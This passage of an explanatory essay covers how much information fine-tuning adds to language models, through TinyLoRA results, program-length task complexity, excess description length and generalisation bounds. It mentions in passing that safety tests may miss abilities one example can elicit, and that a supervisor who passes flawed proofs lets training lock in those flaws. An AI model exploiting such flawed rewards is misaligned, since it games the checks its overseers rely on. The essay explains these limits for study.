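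Results on harder tests are therefore useful evidence. These are the same model's average scores on GSM8K and five more difficult mathematics tests, after training on about 8,500 hard problems:

| Parameters trained | Size at 16 bits each | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million bits | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 122 billion bits | 55.2% |

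The 208-bit update achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and the 3,136-bit update achieved 87%. The first and last rows again come from the earlier study, so differences in setup could affect these shares too.

Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues point out that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems. Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, so some of the 208 bits may have strengthened an existing tendency without encoding anything about which answers were correct. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed smaller updates, as expected if a better prior leaves less to add. All of these tests are in mathematics.

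An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), used an even simpler restriction, training only a few randomly chosen parameters of a model. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across several model families and kinds of task, and it doesn't depend on TinyLoRA's careful choice of directions.

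### The shortest program that adapts the model

One can adapt a model by changing its weights or by putting a few examples in its prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods by treating each as a computer program and counting its length in bits.

The hypothesis in the title is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use. Researchers have disagreed about it partly because "knowledge" and "abilities" are vague. Program length gives researchers something they can measure.

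Let T be a task and δ a target score. The task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

A program that solves school word problems from scratch would have to handle English as well as arithmetic, so it would probably be very long. Now suppose that the program can use a model with weights θ, and that these weights don't count towards its length:

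C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with the help of θ

The difference between C(T, δ) and C(T, δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that many tasks with a high C(T, δ) have a low C(T, δ | θ).

No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs of three kinds and measured how long they were and how well they scored:

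- a prompt with a few worked examples, compressed with the model itself;
- a compressed set of training examples, with instructions to fine-tune the model on them;
- the weights of an adapter.

Prompts usually gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. Program length includes the Python script that runs everything, but not standard software libraries.

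On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Much of that length is ordinary code. The script for a prompt program alone takes up 3,704 bits, so if this was one, its examples added only about 650 bits. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

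Further improvement took far more information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so the last 6 points took roughly 275 times as many bits as all the earlier gains. Even longer programs raised the score only slightly. Whether adaptation takes "little" information therefore depends on the target score. This helps explain the disagreement between supporters of the hypothesis, who found that a few examples improve performance a lot, and critics, who found that performance keeps rising with more training data.

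The study also shows that a fine-tuning update can appear to contain much more information than it does. Other researchers had compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter and taken this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is still about 3 billion bits. But the largest training set in the study compresses to about 30 million bits, and anyone with the original model and that training set can repeat the fine-tuning, so the update adds at most about 30 million bits of information.

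#### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared saved versions of two models from before and after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They also tested randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. No program they tried raised the random version of Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. A short program is therefore useful only with a model that has already learned a great deal.

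The pretrained versions needed long programs to do their best:

| Pretrained model | Task | Best score | Program length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | School mathematics | 58.4% | 50 billion bits |
| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics | 67.6% | 5 million bits |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 68.5% | 25 million bits |

After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect, and the best scores were higher. SmolLM3, for example, reached 82.8% in mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible, and that post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it.

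Part of this reduction may have occurred because both models' post-training included the training data for GSM8K and for IFEval, the instruction-following test. The weights therefore already contained information that a program previously had to supply. The models do need less information from a program on these tasks, but this doesn't show that general post-training would have the same effect on a task it didn't include.

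The program lengths are also upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. The limit of 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 may be especially loose. That is about the size of the entire model, so the program amounts to a replacement set of weights. A program that contained the compressed training data and reran the training might be over a thousand times shorter.

Nobody knows the length of the shortest program that could solve these problems without being given a pretrained model. The program could contain the whole model, which takes about 500 billion bits for 32 billion parameters, but a much shorter solution might exist. The study can therefore show that adaptation needs few bits, but not how many bits the model supplies.

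### Excess description length

Program length says little about what happens during training. Donoway and colleagues define a measure that follows a student from one label to the next. Suppose the student trains on n labelled examples. Its excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = (total surprisal of the n labels, each measured just before the student trains on it) − n × (average surprisal of a new label after training)

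For example, suppose five successive labels have surprisals of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, for a total of 2.8 bits. After training, new labels from the same source have an average surprisal of 0.2 bits, so five of them would have a total surprisal of 1 bit. The EDL is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 bits. It measures how much of the information in the labels turned into better predictions.

The formula can be interpreted in terms of messages between a sender and a receiver. Both have identical copies of the untrained model, the same inputs and the same training recipe, but only the sender has the labels. The sender compresses the first label using the model's predictions and transmits it. Both then train their copies on it, so the copies remain identical, and the sender uses the improved model to compress the second label. After the last label, the receiver has the trained model, although the sender never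 transmitted any weights. The first term in the formula is the total length of the messages. The second is what the total length would be for the same number of new labels compressed with the trained model.

Random labels have an EDL of zero on average, because new ones take as many bits to encode after training as before. A student that memorises 1,000 coin tosses, which take 1,000 bits to transmit, may become overconfident about new tosses. If each new toss then takes 1.2 bits to encode, the EDL is 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 bits, which means training has made the student's predictions worse.

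The film-review student that only had to learn which number meant "positive" has an EDL of 1 bit if it learns ideally. But real training changes a model in small steps, so the student might become confident only gradually. If its surprisal averaged half a bit over the first 100 labels, its EDL would be 50 bits, even though the fact it learned contains only 1 bit.

EDL therefore depends on the training method, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how much information the student absorbs when it learns the task by a particular method, which can be much more than the minimum it needed. Comparisons between tasks are meaningful only if the training method stays the same.

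#### Telling elicitation from teaching

Before training, a model that can't do a task may score the same as one that has the ability but doesn't show it. Donoway and colleagues propose distinguishing them by how EDL changes with the size of the training set. If training elicits an existing ability, most of the improvement should come from the first few examples, whereas a model learning a new ability may need many examples before it generalises at all.

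A simplified example shows the difference. One student needs a single bit, as with the film reviews. The other predicts no better than chance until it has seen 200 yes-or-no labels, and then makes no more mistakes:

| Labels in the training set | EDL, elicitation | Per label | EDL, teaching | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.1 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.01 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 200 | 1 bit | 0.005 | 200 bits | 1 |
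| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.001 | 200 bits | 0.2 |

After 100 labels, the student that needs teaching has received up to 100 bits, but its loss on new labels has not fallen, so its EDL is still zero. EDL per label then rises as the student begins to generalise and falls once it has little left to learn. In the elicitation case, EDL per label falls from the start.

Such a delay can occur when a task has many parts. Suppose it requires 50 separate facts, and each example shows one at random. The student needs about 225 examples on average to see all 50, because later examples increasingly repeat facts it has already seen.

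A model that needs teaching can look at first like one that needs only elicitation, because the information per example falls as the model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

They also summarise a companion paper's experiments with Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning. As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. Shuffling the labels brought EDL per token close to zero. The best evidence that prior ability causes the difference is an intervention in which the researchers first taught a model a related skill, multiplication in a different notation, and then trained it on the original task. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

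*Bits That Count* (2026) extends the evidence to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a model to reach similar performance took orders of magnitude more information. A simple safety test of the model before fine-tuning might not distinguish a dangerous ability that one example can bring out from one that someone would have to teach with a large dataset, although the first is a more immediate risk.

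EDL covers learning from labels and demonstrations. Donoway and colleagues say that reinforcement learning would require further theory, so EDL doesn't yet apply to the verdicts in the 13-parameter experiment. EDL also can't measure how a student's predictions improved. A student that has learned a shortcut can have the same EDL as one that has learned the intended method, if the shortcut works equally well on the test data.

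### Why small updates matter for generalization

A model might do well on its training problems because it has memorised the answers. A small update can store few answers, which makes it possible to prove a minimum accuracy on new problems.

Suppose someone chooses an update without looking at the m training problems. The chance that its accuracy on those problems is higher than its true accuracy by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²), a standard result about averages of random samples. Training, however, picks an update because it does well on those problems. If updates are C bits long, there are at most 2^C of them, so the chance that any of them is that lucky is at most

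2^C × e^(−2mt²)

To keep this chance below 5%, t must grow roughly with the square root of C / m. A longer update makes training more likely to find something that works only by luck.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend this argument to language models that sample their answers at random. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's accuracy on new problems is no lower than its accuracy on the training problems minus

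(1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln (2/δ)) / 2m)

where n is the number of answers per problem used to measure the accuracy. For 7,500 training problems, a confidence of 95% and a large n, the penalties are:

| Size of update | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 208 bits | 10 |
| 1,920 bits | 30 |
| 4,358 bits | 45 |
| 320,000 bits | 385 |

A model that solved 91% of the training problems after a 208-bit update would therefore solve at least about 81% of new ones. For a 320,000-bit update, the formula gives a lower bound of −294%, which is uninformative because accuracy can't be negative. The formula stops being informative at about 21,600 bits, or nearly 3 bits per training problem.

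A guarantee of 81% is impressive for a model that started at 76%, but it doesn't show that training helped if the model started at 88.2%.

A model can generalise well even when the formula gives a useless guarantee, as rank-1 adapters with millions of parameters do. An ordinary test is a simpler way to find out whether it does. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for test problems that played no part in training. With 1,000 such problems, the penalty is about 4 points, whatever the size of the update. The first result is more useful for explaining why a model generalises, since it connects good performance on new problems to how little the model could have stored about the training problems.

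Only the size of the finished update matters, however much information went into the search for it. Zhu and colleagues take advantage of this. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and an ordinary adapter. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, with a TinyLoRA adapter, to learn from the teacher's token-by-token scores. Finally, they rounded each number in the small adapter to one of five values, so each number takes about 2.3 bits to store.

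The small adapters kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems per subject, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 points below the accuracy the models achieved and 9–51 points above the untrained model's accuracy. Training the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning lowered the guaranteed accuracy by an average of 15 points. The detailed scores helped the student find a good short update, even though they contained far more information than the update could hold.

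These guarantees apply only to new problems from the same source as the training problems, and they cover only what the reward measures. If a supervisor always passes proofs with a certain hidden flaw, a short update can guarantee a high pass rate on new proofs even if they contain that flaw.

### Tasks with checkable answers and capable models

Nearly all these measurements come from tasks whose answers are easy to check. A GSM8K answer is a number, and a program can check whether a reply follows the instructions in IFEval. The methods depend on such checks because calculating task complexity requires a score for every output, and calculating excess description length requires correct labels for the test data. Neither quantity can be calculated for research proposals that no available reviewer can judge, even if a short update would make the student write good ones.

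The models were also close to succeeding before any supervision. By the earlier formula for raising a pass rate, a student that passes each problem 76% of the time has to move at least 0.11 bits per problem to reach 91%, whereas the example proof, with a pass rate of only 2^−400, required 400 bits.

A short update could still cause a change that large. An instruction to answer in French takes a few dozen bits, yet it makes the model quite likely to write long French texts that it would otherwise almost never have written. Similarly, a student might be able to write the proof but almost never do so, and 208 well-chosen bits might change that. But verdicts on the student's own attempts would be very unlikely to provide those bits, because none of the attempts would pass.
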